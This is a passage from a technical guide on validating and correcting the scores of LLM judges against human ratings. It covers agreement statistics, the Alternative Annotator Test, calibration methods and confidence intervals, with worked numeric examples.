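| Pearson correlation | .96 | .96 | No |
| Spearman correlation | .97 | .97 | No |
| Cohen's kappa | −.03 | .74 | Yes |
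| Quadratic weighted kappa | .75 | .92 | Yes |
| ICC, consistency | .94 | .94 | No |
| ICC, absolute agreement | .77 | .93 | Yes |
| Krippendorff's alpha | .74 | .93 | Yes |

This judge's scores are highly correlated with the human scores, but if a text needs a 4 to pass, seven texts pass under the judge's scores and four under the human scores. A reader told only about the correlation could easily conclude that the judge's scores are accurate. The same problem appeared on a larger scale in the essay audit, where judges with nearly equal correlations differed widely in severity.

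Even the measures that respond to a shift can make it look harmless. The judge here gets 80% of the scores wrong, yet its weighted kappa of .75 seems respectable. Kappa is that high because the texts range from very poor to excellent, so pairing the scores at random would produce errors much larger than one point. None of the measures in the table shows the direction of the error, and a judge that scored every text too low could have the same mean absolute error. The mean difference, +0.8 here, is the simplest way to show the direction, and any validation of a judge should report it next to the correlation.

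### Human agreement as a benchmark

Whether .75 is good enough depends partly on how closely people agree with each other. Suppose a second person scores the ten texts 2, 2, 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, 4 and 5.

| Compared with the first person | Judge | Second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pearson correlation | .96 | .85 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | .75 | .84 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Exact agreement | 20% | 50% |
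| Mean difference | +0.8 | +0.1 |

The judge does better than the second person on correlation but worse on every other measure in the table. The second person rates some items too high and others too low, and these errors disturb the ranking but nearly cancel out in the mean. Researchers who reported only correlations could conclude that the judge had surpassed human raters.

The comparison also has to be fair to the human raters. Researchers often compare a judge with the average of several raters, but compare individual raters only with one another. An average contains less noise than a single rating, so high agreement is easier for the judge to reach. A fairer method leaves out one rater and compares both that rater and the judge with the rest.

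### What published validations find

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies that used language models to grade clinical notes, medical answers and similar texts. OpenAI models were the most common judges, especially GPT-4o. The review compares results from studies that measured how well the judges agreed with human experts.

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
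| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation (Pearson or Spearman) | 13 | .40 | .69 | .94 |
| Agreement rate | 13 | .66 | .83 | .96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | .59 | .78 | .88 |

The review's highest correlation with human ratings was DeepSeek-R1's, on the behaviour dimension of a psychosocial safety rubric. GPT-4o's correlation was only .48 on replies to people seeking counselling. The judge in the ten-text example had a correlation of .96, higher than any in the review. The review rightly treats correlation and agreement as separate kinds of evidence.

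Measured agreement can depend as much on the choice of human reference as on the choice of judge. In one study from the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. A match with at least one expert becomes more likely as experts are added, so researchers who report a figure like 83% need to describe how they combined the human ratings.

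In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed facts inside language models and used DeepSeek V4 Flash to grade the models' answers from 0 to 5. The judge wrote a short rationale before each score and was instructed to choose the lower score when uncertain. Human raters scored 100 of the answers with the same rubric, and the paper reports averages.

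| Criterion | Judge average | Human average | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use of the new fact | 3.21 | 3.17 | .88 | .86 |
| Fluency | 4.34 | 4.39 | .86 | .75 |

On average, the judge's scores are neither inflated nor unusually harsh. But scores that are too high and too low could cancel out in the average, and the paper reports neither the mean absolute error nor how well the human raters agreed with each other. The task may also have been easier than grading essays, because telling a 5 from a 0 takes less judgment than choosing between a 3 and a 4. For one of the edited models, about 57% of the answers got a 5 for using the new fact and 24% got a 0.

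In the interview study, Han and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge interpretations from five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the five models, the Spearman correlation between the judge's average scores and the human averages was .60 (p = .28).

Five models are too few to support any conclusion from this correlation. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and 42 of those rankings give a correlation of at least .60, positive or negative, so a judge that ranked the models at random would do so 35% of the time. The paper's p-value of .28 appears to come from an approximation that works poorly with so few models. The study also reports a correlation of .90 between the judge's faithfulness scores and people's coherence scores, with a p-value of .04. Counting the rankings gives .08 instead, and this was one of 20 correlations in the same table.

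The judge's average score was higher than the human average for all five models, by 0.91 points overall. This gap is consistent with inflation, but it could come partly from differences in criteria and sample size. The judge scored faithfulness, correctness and coherence, while the people scored accuracy, nuance and coherence. The judge's averages also covered 712 interpretations per model, while the human averages covered only 12.

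### Scores that crowd at one level

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the top coherence score to 59 of the 60 interpretations that people had rated. A correlation between its scores and the human ratings would depend entirely on the one exception. If all 60 had received the same score, the correlation would be undefined, because the formula would divide by zero.

Crowding can, however, raise exact agreement. If people give a 5 to 90 of 100 texts and a 4 to the rest, a judge that always prints a 5 reaches 90% exact agreement and a mean absolute error of 0.1. Its kappa is 0 because shuffling its scores would not change the agreement. The health review includes a milder case. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with experts 80% of the time but had a kappa of only .59, which implies that about 51% agreement was expected by chance.

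However, a good judge can still have a low kappa. When nearly all texts deserve the same score, a few small errors can bring kappa close to zero, even if they hardly matter to the user. Reporting the exact agreement rate and the distribution of both human and judge scores makes it easier to tell whether a low kappa reflects a poor judge or a lack of variation in the scores.

A narrow sample can change the result. Suppose the researcher had collected only the last four of the ten texts, which the person scored 4, 4, 5 and 5. The judge gave all four a 5, so the correlation is undefined and weighted kappa is 0, whereas the correlation across all ten texts is .96. The judge's scores help separate poor texts from excellent ones, but not good texts from excellent ones. A user who needs to separate good from excellent should collect extra texts at the upper levels and analyse them separately.

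### Sample size and confidence intervals

Ten texts are enough to illustrate the measures but too few to validate a judge. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data, is about .84 to .99 for the correlation and 6% to 51% for exact agreement. For the mean difference of 0.8, it is 0.5 to 1.1. This last interval is entirely above zero, so there is good evidence that the judge's scores are inflated, but the amount is uncertain.

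Real judges usually make more varied errors. The next table assumes a correlation of .70, close to the median in the health review, and errors with a standard deviation of one point.

| Texts | 95% interval for a correlation of .70 | Margin for the mean difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | .13 to .92 | ±0.72 |
| 50 | .52 to .82 | ±0.28 |
| 100 | .58 to .79 | ±0.20 |
| 400 | .65 to .75 | ±0.10 |

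A hundred texts are enough to detect inflation of half a point, but too few to distinguish a judge whose true correlation with human ratings is .65 from one whose correlation is .75. With 20 texts at each level of the scale, the estimate of the judge's error at any one level has a margin of almost half a point.

Weighted kappa and alpha have no equally simple formula for a confidence interval, so researchers usually bootstrap them. A program draws as many texts as the sample contains, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the statistic for this new sample, repeats the process a thousand times or more, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Each text must keep all its ratings when it is drawn. A hundred texts scored on four criteria count as a hundred texts, because the four scores for one text are related.

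A correlation needs a confidence interval even when its p-value is tiny. In the study by Ye and colleagues, the correlations' p-values are all far below .001, but they only rule out a correlation of zero, which hardly anyone would expect from a working judge. For the correlation of .88, a confidence interval from .83 to .92 is more useful.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

None of these statistics comes with a cutoff for deciding when a judge may replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It requires at least three human raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 texts. For example, suppose a third person scores the ten texts 1, 3, 2, 3, 3, 2, 5, 4, 5 and 4.

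1. Leave out one rater. For each text, measure how far that rater's score and the judge's score are from the scores of the remaining raters, using root-mean-square error. With the first person left out, the others gave text 3 a 1 and a 2. The first person's 2 is closer to these than the judge's 3.
2. Count how often the judge is at least as close as the left-out rater, and how often the rater is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both. The judge manages this on 7 of the 10 texts, and the first person on all 10.
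3. Subtract a margin from the human share, because judges are cheaper than people. Calderon and colleagues use .2 when the raters are experts, .15 for skilled raters and .1 for crowd workers. A paired t-test then checks whether the judge's share is significantly higher than what remains. With the expert margin, .7 would have to exceed 1.0 − .2 = .8, and it doesn't.
4. Repeat this for every rater and correct the p-values for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

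The judge's share is .8 against the second and third people, and theirs is .9. The difference is within the expert margin, but ten texts are far too few to make the result significant. The judge doesn't win against anyone, so it fails the test. It would need at least 30 texts, the minimum for the t-test, to have a chance of passing.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets, three of which used scores from 1 to 5. The table shows GPT-4o's results with a plain prompt.

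| Texts | Average correlation between raters | GPT-4o's correlation with human scores | Raters GPT-4o won against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts for chatbots | .41 | .47 | 69% |
| Restaurant reviews | .67 | .80 | 90% |
| News summaries (SummEval) | .74 | .54 | 0% |

GPT-4o's scores correlated more strongly with the human ratings on the summaries than on the prompts, but it passed on the prompts and failed on the summaries. The experts who rated the summaries agreed closely with one another, which made them hard to match. None of the six judges passed on the full set of summaries when given a plain prompt. In a smaller test with 100 summaries at a time, adding four graded examples let GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro win against more than half of the raters on average. The researchers credit the examples with bringing the judges' score distributions closer to the human ones.

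On the summaries, Mistral 7B's scores had a correlation of only .12 with the human scores, yet they were at least as close to the remaining experts' scores as the left-out expert's were 62% of the time. The figure for GPT-4o was 48%. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the human scores being clustered together. A judge that often gives the most common score will be close to the experts on many summaries even if it barely distinguishes good ones from bad ones.

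The test also counts which score is closer but not by how much, so it may overrate a judge that is usually right but sometimes three points off. It is easier to pass when the human raters are weak, which is why Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report agreement among the raters as well. A judge that matches individual raters may still be worse than the average of three, so if a project uses such averages, passing the test doesn't show that the judge can replace the whole panel.

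Every rater also has to score enough of the same texts, which rarely happens when hundreds of online workers rate a few texts each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its program draws a bootstrap sample of texts and three human ratings for each, computes Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three ratings with the judge's and computes alpha again. The judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by at most 10% in at least 95% of the samples. For example, if the human alpha is .60, disagreement is .40, so alpha may fall by .04.

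Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets with step-by-step prompts, and judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations. On the SummEval summaries, agreement among the human raters (alpha) was .60. Substituting Gemini 3.1 Pro for one rater raised it to .65, while substituting GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to .54, a larger drop than the test allows. On a dataset about persuasiveness, all 11 judges lowered alpha from .31 to .18 or less. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods for each judge raised the number of passes to 95, but some of the extra passes may be luck, since each additional prompt is another chance to pass.

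The researchers could check the test itself on one dataset of small photographs, because the correct labels were known. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but naming the object in a photograph is very different from scoring an essay. The test also becomes meaningless when people barely agree, because replacing one noisy rating with another changes little. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass when the human alpha was below .1, and Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least .2.

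Both tests require evidence that the judge is good enough, so a judge tested on too few texts fails. By contrast, the final step that DeShong and colleagues propose keeps a judge if its agreement with experts is "not distinguishable" from the experts' agreement with one another. With 20 texts, the intervals would be so wide that even a mediocre judge could pass. DeShong and colleagues point out that finding no difference is not evidence of equivalence.

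### Texts with more than one defensible score

All these methods assume that when the judge and the raters differ, at least one of them is wrong. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) object in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that many texts have no single correct rating. Raters may reasonably disagree about whether a long answer is more helpful than a short one, or whether a remark is toxic in a given culture. A careful rater may also find two answers equally acceptable and pick one only because the form requires a choice.

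They describe the ratings on a form with a simple model:

O = F × E × θ

θ is the share of raters who would, on careful reflection, accept each set of answers, such as "only 3" or "3 or 4". E describes mistakes in applying the rubric, and F describes how people choose one answer when they accept several. The form records only O, the share of raters who picked each answer. Different combinations of F and θ can produce the same O, so we can't tell from O alone which answers the raters would have accepted.

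This matters when people and judges choose differently between acceptable scores. Suppose every rater would accept a 3 or a 4 for a text, but most write down a 3. One judge also accepts both scores but gives a 4. Another accepts only a 3 and gives that. The second judge does better in the usual comparison, although the first accepts the same scores as the raters. In the ten-text example, if people would accept a 4 as readily as a 3 for texts 4 to 6, the judge gives an acceptable score to five texts instead of two. The other five scores are still a point too high.

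Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences by having five commercial language models judge whether comments were toxic. The judge they selected with common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several acceptable answers. The size of this effect may differ for scores from 1 to 5. Confusing two neighbouring scores is usually a smaller error than confusing "toxic" with "not toxic", but raters probably accept both neighbouring scores more often than they accept both toxicity labels.

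One way to check a judge is to let raters mark every score they consider defensible and see whether the judge's score is among them. This check can be too lenient. If raters accept 2, 3 and 4 for most texts, a judge that always gives a 3 will pass on most of them. Asking the judge for its own set of defensible scores and comparing the two sets prevents this.

Disagreement between raters needs different treatment from one rater's uncertainty. If half of the raters give a satirical poem a 1 and half give it a 5, the average is 3, a score none of them would agree with. Comparing the judge's probability for each score with the share of raters who chose it preserves this split. The test by Omar and colleagues mainly measures whether a judge preserves what the raters have in common, and in their simulations a judge that followed the larger of two groups passed easily. They suggest running the test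 separately for each group when both views matter, which requires at least three ratings per text from each group.

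## Correcting scores with a human-rated sample and stating their uncertainty

A correction is a rule that turns a judge's score into an estimate of the human score. Fitting the rule requires a human-rated sample, but applying it to new texts takes almost no extra work.

### Four corrections on the ten texts

The simplest correction subtracts the mean difference, 0.8 in the ten-text example, from every score. It assumes that the judge is off by the same amount at every level. This is wrong here, so the two texts that the judge had scored correctly drop from 5 to 4.2, but the mean absolute error still falls from 0.80 to 0.32.

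A fitted line lets the error grow or shrink steadily along the scale. For the ten texts, least squares gives

human score ≈ 1.2 × judge score − 1.6.

The slope equals r × (standard deviation of the human scores / standard deviation of the judge's scores), where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If r is low, the line is nearly flat and every corrected score is close to the human average. This reduces the error on individual texts but makes the corrected scores less spread out than the human ones. Leaving r out of the slope gives the corrected scores the same spread as the human scores, but the errors on individual texts are larger.

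The third method replaces each judge score with the average human score of the texts that received it. The four texts that the judge gave a 5 have human scores of 4, 4, 5 and 5, so a judge's 5 becomes 4.5. This method assumes nothing about how the judge's error changes from one score level to the next, but it needs many more ratings. If human scores vary by about one point within each level, a margin of ±0.2 takes about 100 texts per level, whereas the mean difference needs only 100 in total. Isotonic regression is a variant that merges neighbouring levels when their averages are in the wrong order.

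Ordered regression predicts the probability of each human score. For each score k from 1 to 4, it fits

log [P(human score ≤ k) / P(human score > k)] = aₖ − b × judge score.

This model uses the order of the scores without assuming that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. It does assume that one slope, b, fits all the steps. With four thresholds and a slope, it has as many numbers to estimate as a five-level table, but texts at every level contribute to the estimate of the slope. Ten texts are too few to estimate b here, because the judge's 2s, 3s and 4s predict the human score perfectly and the estimate grows without limit unless the software penalises large values. As b grows, the predictions approach those of the table of averages, with human scores of 4 and 5 equally likely when the judge gives a 5.

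*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fits a model of this kind that can also include other features of the text. Including length, for example, could correct the scores of a judge that rewards long answers.

| Correction | Judge's 2 becomes | 3 | 4 | 5 | Error on the ten texts | Error on left-out texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | .80 | .80 |
| Subtract the mean difference | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | .32 | .36 |
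| Fitted line | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.4 | .28 | .36 |
| Average human score per level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | .20 | .30 (nine texts) |

No correction that uses only the judge's score can get below .20. The judge gave a 5 to every text that people rated 4 or 5, so any such correction must give all of these texts the same score. Telling them apart requires more information, such as the score probabilities or a score on another criterion.

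The second-to-last column understates the methods' errors because it measures them on the same texts used to fit the methods. The last column measures the error on each text after fitting the correction to the other nine. By this measure, the line is no more accurate than simple subtraction. The table of averages has no prediction for text 1, because the judge gave no other text a 2. A user should hold back some of the human-rated texts for testing or use this kind of cross-validation.

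### How many human ratings a correction needs

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, covering 17 corrections on five datasets with five-point scales. The main judges were GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B. The test set was 30% of the texts.

The method they recommend, quantile matching, compares the distribution of the judge's scores with that of the human scores, without pairing scores by text. If 60% of the judge's scores are 4 or lower and 60% of the human scores are 3 or lower, a judge's 4 becomes a 3. The table shows median results for this method and two of the corrections above. Distribution distance is how far scores would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The figures without correction are calculated from the percentage improvements in the paper.

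| Correction | Mean absolute error | Exact agreement | Distribution distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | .77 | 42% | .36 |
| Quantile matching | .53 | 55% | .26 |
| Fitted line | .55 | 56% | .36 |
| Isotonic regression | .57 | 57% | .40 |

All three corrections reduce the error by about a quarter to a third, so choosing among them matters much less than applying one. The comparison may also favour quantile matching and the line, because both update after every new human rating and the paper appears to use their best result on the test texts, whereas isotonic regression is fitted only once. Isotonic regression made the distribution less like the human one, as expected, because it pulls uncertain scores towards the average. The median rank correlation with human scores was .494 before and after correction.

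Quantile matching can't correct poor ranking, a weakness this comparison doesn't show. The poorly ranking judge in the first section already has the same score distribution as the human raters, so quantile matching would leave every score unchanged. A fitted line would have a slope of only 0.23, which would move all of the judge's scores close to the average.

Using more human ratings reduced the error only slightly. For methods fitted once, using all the available ratings instead of a tenth of them reduced the error by only 4.3%. For methods that update continuously, stopping after 100 ratings gave an error about 2% higher than using all of them, and stopping after 200 made almost no difference. The kind of task mattered more than the number of ratings. No method worked well on BiGGen Bench, which has a different rubric for each item, so Subasic and colleagues advise fitting a separate correction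 for each criterion or rubric. They also found that correction can make a cheap judge competitive. After correction, GPT-OSS-20b's error was only .02 higher than GPT-5's, averaged over all methods.

With fewer than 100 ratings, it helps to restrict the form of the correction. The method of Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026), in *CORDIAL*, starts from the judge's score probabilities and has five adjustable numbers. One version is

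P(human score = z) = ρ × G(z; s × m + d) + (1 − ρ) × π(z).

m is the judge's probability-weighted mean, s stretches the scale and d shifts it. G is a bell-shaped distribution centered on the stretched and shifted mean, and its width is the fourth number. π is the overall distribution of human scores, and ρ sets how much weight the judge gets relative to π. The fifth number, a temperature, makes the judge's probabilities less extreme before m is computed.

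The researchers tested the method mainly with Qwen2.5 7B, which predicted the star ratings customers gave in Amazon reviews. They measured log loss, the average of −log(probability of the correct score), so lower is better.

| Correction (music reviews) | 20 human ratings | 200 human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.339 | 1.339 |
| Ordered regression | .787 | .454 |
| Dirichlet calibration (30 adjustable numbers) | .982 | .449 |
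| CORDIAL | .473 | .420 |

Part of CORDIAL's lead comes from combining its own corrections with three standard ones, which together reached .519 without them, using 20 ratings. The gain over those three is also in the probabilities, not in how often the most likely score is right.

Flexible methods eventually catch up. If δ is the advantage in log loss that a flexible method would have with unlimited data, it should overtake at about

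n = (difference in adjustable numbers) / (2δ).

For the music reviews, δ is .018, so the formula gives 25 / .036, or about 700 ratings. Dirichlet calibration first had a clear lead at 1,000.

### LLM-Rubric and its successors

Asking the judge several questions can supply information that a single score lacks. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-3.5 answer nine questions about conversations with an IT help chatbot, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. One question was about overall satisfaction, and the others covered qualities such as conciseness and citations. A small neural network then used the probabilities of all the answers to predict how a particular human rater would answer. Besides its shared weights, the network had weights specific to each rater, because the 24 raters used the scale very differently.

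The researchers trained the network on 741 sets of ratings of synthetic conversations, then tested it on 223 conversations that raters had held with the chatbots.

| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Typical error | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5's probability-weighted mean | .90 | .14 |
| The satisfaction question alone, corrected | .78 | .21 |
| All nine questions, corrected | .42 | .35 |
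| All nine questions, without rater-specific weights | .60 | .20 |

GPT-3.5's own satisfaction score estimated the level of satisfaction less accurately than always predicting the training average, which gave an error of .82. Most of the improvement came from the extra questions, and adjusting for individual raters also helped considerably.

The low error and the modest correlation are hard to reconcile, though. On the synthetic conversations, the constant prediction again had an error of .82, and the network reached an error of .40 with a correlation of .40. If both figures cover the same ratings, the error at that correlation should be at least about .82 × √(1 − .40²) = .75. The correlations may have been calculated within each rater and then averaged, but the paper doesn't describe them that way.

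LLM-Rubric is now mainly of historical interest because of its judge, but later work has developed its ideas. CORDIAL also corrects score probabilities, but it has far fewer adjustable parameters and can combine several models. *SAJA*, described in the section on the four criteria, is another successor.

### Intervals around a single score

Even a corrected score can be far from what a person would give, so it is useful to state a range. Conformal prediction is a general method for this. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

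1. Take n human-rated texts that played no part in fitting the correction.
2. Calculate the absolute error on each and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a 90% interval, take the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add that error to each new score and subtract it to get the ends of the interval.

If the new texts come from the same source as the rated ones, at least 90% of these intervals will contain the human score. For the ten uncorrected texts, the position is 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10. The tenth error is 1, so a judge's score of 4 becomes "3 to 5". With fewer than nine rated texts, the method can't give a 90% interval.

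Kumar and colleagues applied a more elaborate version to three judges that work with images: LLaVA-Critic-7B, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges scored 5,717 answers from 14 kinds of task, using the five-level rubric from the first section. Each answer also had one human rating. A small network turned the judge's five score probabilities into a distribution over human scores. The researchers set the 90% intervals on half of the answers and tested them on the other half, over ten random splits.

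Scores ran from 1 to 5, so an interval could be at most 4 points wide. The average width was 2.85 points for Gemini, 3.05 for LLaVA-Critic and 3.13 for Phi-4. For LLaVA-Critic, widths ranged from 2.08 on a test about image aesthetics to 3.50 on questions about infographics. With the ends rounded to whole scores, 69% of LLaVA-Critic's intervals covered the whole scale.

These intervals contain little information about individual answers. People gave only 11% of the answers a 1, so a fixed interval of 2 to 5, with a width of 3, would contain the human score 89% of the time without any judge. The 90% guarantee also holds only on average. Before rounding, LLaVA-Critic's intervals contained the human score for just 53% of the answers that people gave a 1, the answers a user may most want to catch.

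The paper concludes that these judges can rank but cannot score. Its main evidence is that on some tasks, the judges' scores correlate relatively well with human scores but have wide intervals. On questions about charts, LLaVA-Critic had its highest correlation with human scores, .51, but its intervals had an average width of 3.08. On questions about Wikipedia images, the correlation was only .16, but the intervals were narrower, with an average width of 2.38.

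Much of this contrast may be simple arithmetic. The error that remains after fitting a line is proportional to

standard deviation of the human scores × √(1 − r²).

A correlation of .51 reduces the error by only 14%, and halving it would take a correlation of .87. At the correlations in this study, the interval's width therefore depends mostly on how much the human scores vary, which has little to do with the judge. A judge with a correlation of .51 is also not very good at ranking. The results support the claim that a correlation of this size is far too low for trusting individual scores.

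Better human ratings and a clearer task can make the intervals much narrower. On Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions each scored by several people, LLaVA-Critic's correlation was .91 and its average interval was 0.68 points wide. But on a subset of the same captions, Phi-4's correlation was only .13 and its interval width was still 3.60. Setting the intervals separately for easy, medium and hard tasks also helped a little, narrowing LLaVA-Critic's rounded intervals on the easy tasks from 3.55 to 2.96.

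### Corrected averages for whole systems

Often the user needs only the average quality of a chatbot's answers, and errors on single answers matter less. Prediction-powered inference estimates this average from a large judged set and a small human-rated sample:

corrected average = judge's average on all texts − average of (judge score − human score) on the sample.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no verdicts, the result is unbiased for any sample size. The expected value of the first term is the true human average plus the judge's bias, and the expected value of the second is that same bias, so the bias cancels. This holds only if the sample is random.

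Suppose the ten texts were drawn at random from 1,000 answers by one chatbot, and the judge's average score over all 1,000 is 4.1. Subtracting the mean difference of 0.8 gives a corrected average of 3.3. The earlier interval for that difference, 0.5 to 1.1, puts the corrected average between about 3.0 and 3.6. Judging another 10,000 answers would hardly narrow this range, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the ten human ratings.

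A poor judge can make this estimate less precise than the human ratings alone. If judge and human scores have the same spread, this happens when their correlation is below about .5. A refinement therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

corrected average = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all texts − judge's average on the sample).

With λ = 1, this is the first formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best value of λ is the slope of the fitted line described above. The judge then makes n human ratings worth as much as

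n / (1 − r² × (1 − n / N))

ratings, where N is the total number of judged texts. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses this formula to decide whether a judge is worth using. For 100 human ratings and 1,000 judged texts, it gives:

| Correlation with human scores | Equivalent number of human ratings |
| --- | --- |
| .30 | 109 |
| .50 | 129 |
| .70 | 179 |
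| .90 | 369 |

Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least .4 (r ≈ .63) and advises against using the judge below .2 (r ≈ .45). Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human ratings for each system, with an absolute minimum of 15, so the ten texts wouldn't be enough. The sample must not include texts used to improve the judge's prompt, because they would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

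The correction is most important when comparing two systems, because a judge can be biased towards one of them. Arawjo illustrates this with simulated data on a chatbot that gives written feedback, with and without instructions to write plainly. The judge, which favoured long answers, gave 60 answers from each version a score out of 25. It scored the plain version 0.08 points lower. With 15 human ratings per version, the corrected estimate was 1.43 points higher for the plain version (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32). The judge agreed closely with the human ratings (intraclass correlation .83).

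The correction is still needed when agreement is high. In simulations with 1-to-5 scores, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when agreement was between .80 and .90 on several common measures. A likely reason is that a more consistent judge's scores have less random variation, so even a small bias looks statistically significant.

Some judges add little information even after correction. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 combinations of judge model and prompt with 4,501 ratings by workers, who scored AI output for tasks in their own occupation from 1 to 9. Correction removed most of the bias in the average, but the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. By the formula above, adding these scores to 100 human ratings gives no more precision than 109 human ratings alone. The paper also found small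 gains at best. Each output had only one rating, so noise in the workers' scores accounts for some of the unexplained variation.

The same study shows that a nearly correct average doesn't guarantee a correct pass rate. Workers gave 61.1% of the outputs a 7 or higher, which counted as acceptable, while the judges' pass rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. GPT-OSS-120B's average was only 0.12 points too high, but its pass rate was 17.3 percentage points too high because many of its scores were close to the threshold. To correct a pass rate, a user can replace each score with 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, then apply the same formulas. In the ten-text example with a pass mark of 4, the judge passes 70% of the texts and the human rater passes 40%, so the correction lowers the judge's pass rate by 30 percentage points.

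An older approach works from the judge's error rates. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, used it to estimate how often one system's output is better than another's, with judges such as GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. If the judge is right in a share q₀ of the cases that system A should win and q₁ of those that B should win, then

true win rate of A = (observed win rate + q₁ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

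For example, an observed win rate of 65% with q₀ = .8 and q₁ = .7 implies a true rate of .35 / .5 = 70%. When q₀ + q₁ is close to 1, the judge is little better than guessing, and small errors in the estimated rates cause large errors in the corrected win rate.

### Scores from different questions on one scale

Comparing answers to the same question gives a fine ranking but no common scale. The best of ten answers to a hard question may be worse than the worst of ten answers to an easy one. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, address this problem for search results. Their judge, Qwen3.5-397B, first compares the documents found for each query, which gives every document a score θ within that query. It then checks each document against five yes-or-no criteria, from "on topic" to "thorough". The two are linked by

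P(document passes criterion c) = σ(γ × (τ × θ + α − β)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. β is the difficulty of the criterion, and γ is how sharply it separates good documents from bad ones. Both are the same for every query. α and τ shift and stretch the scores for one query until they fit its documents' answers on the shared criteria.

To test the result, 46 people graded documents without seeing the judge's scores. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from .538 to .795, while the order of the documents within each query stayed the same. The starting correlation was easy to improve on because scores from comparisons have an arbitrary zero point for each query.

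This method needs human ratings only to check the result. But it takes its scale from the judge's own yes-or-no answers, so if the judge is too lenient on a criterion for every query, all the scores will be too high. Correcting that still requires human ratings.

### When a correction expires

A correction fits one model, one prompt and one kind of text. A new prompt can make it wrong, and so can a new model version, as the shifts in the essay audit show. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) warns that scores from a new judge aren't comparable with human scores or with those of earlier judges. It recommends an anchor set, a fixed group of human-rated texts that every new judge also scores. Matching the average and spread of the new judge's scores on these texts to those of the human ratings gives a new correction without collecting more ratings.

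An anchor set can't show whether the texts being scored have changed. In the ten-text example, a judge's 5 becomes 4.5 because people gave half of those texts a 4 and half a 5. Suppose a better chatbot's answers also get 5s from the judge, but people would give 90% of them a 5 and the rest a 4. The right value is then 4.9, but the old table would still give 4.5 and miss much of the improvement. Having people rate a fresh random sample of the new chatbot's answers would reveal the difference.

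The right correction can also depend on the subject of the texts. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that a simple linear correction for each measure worked well for retail conversations, where judge and human scores correlated above .9, but it advises setting corrections separately for each domain. Corrections were unreliable for measures on which the human scores depended heavily on the rater. For those measures, replacing the human raters can make a correction outdated even if the judge, the prompt and the texts stay the same.
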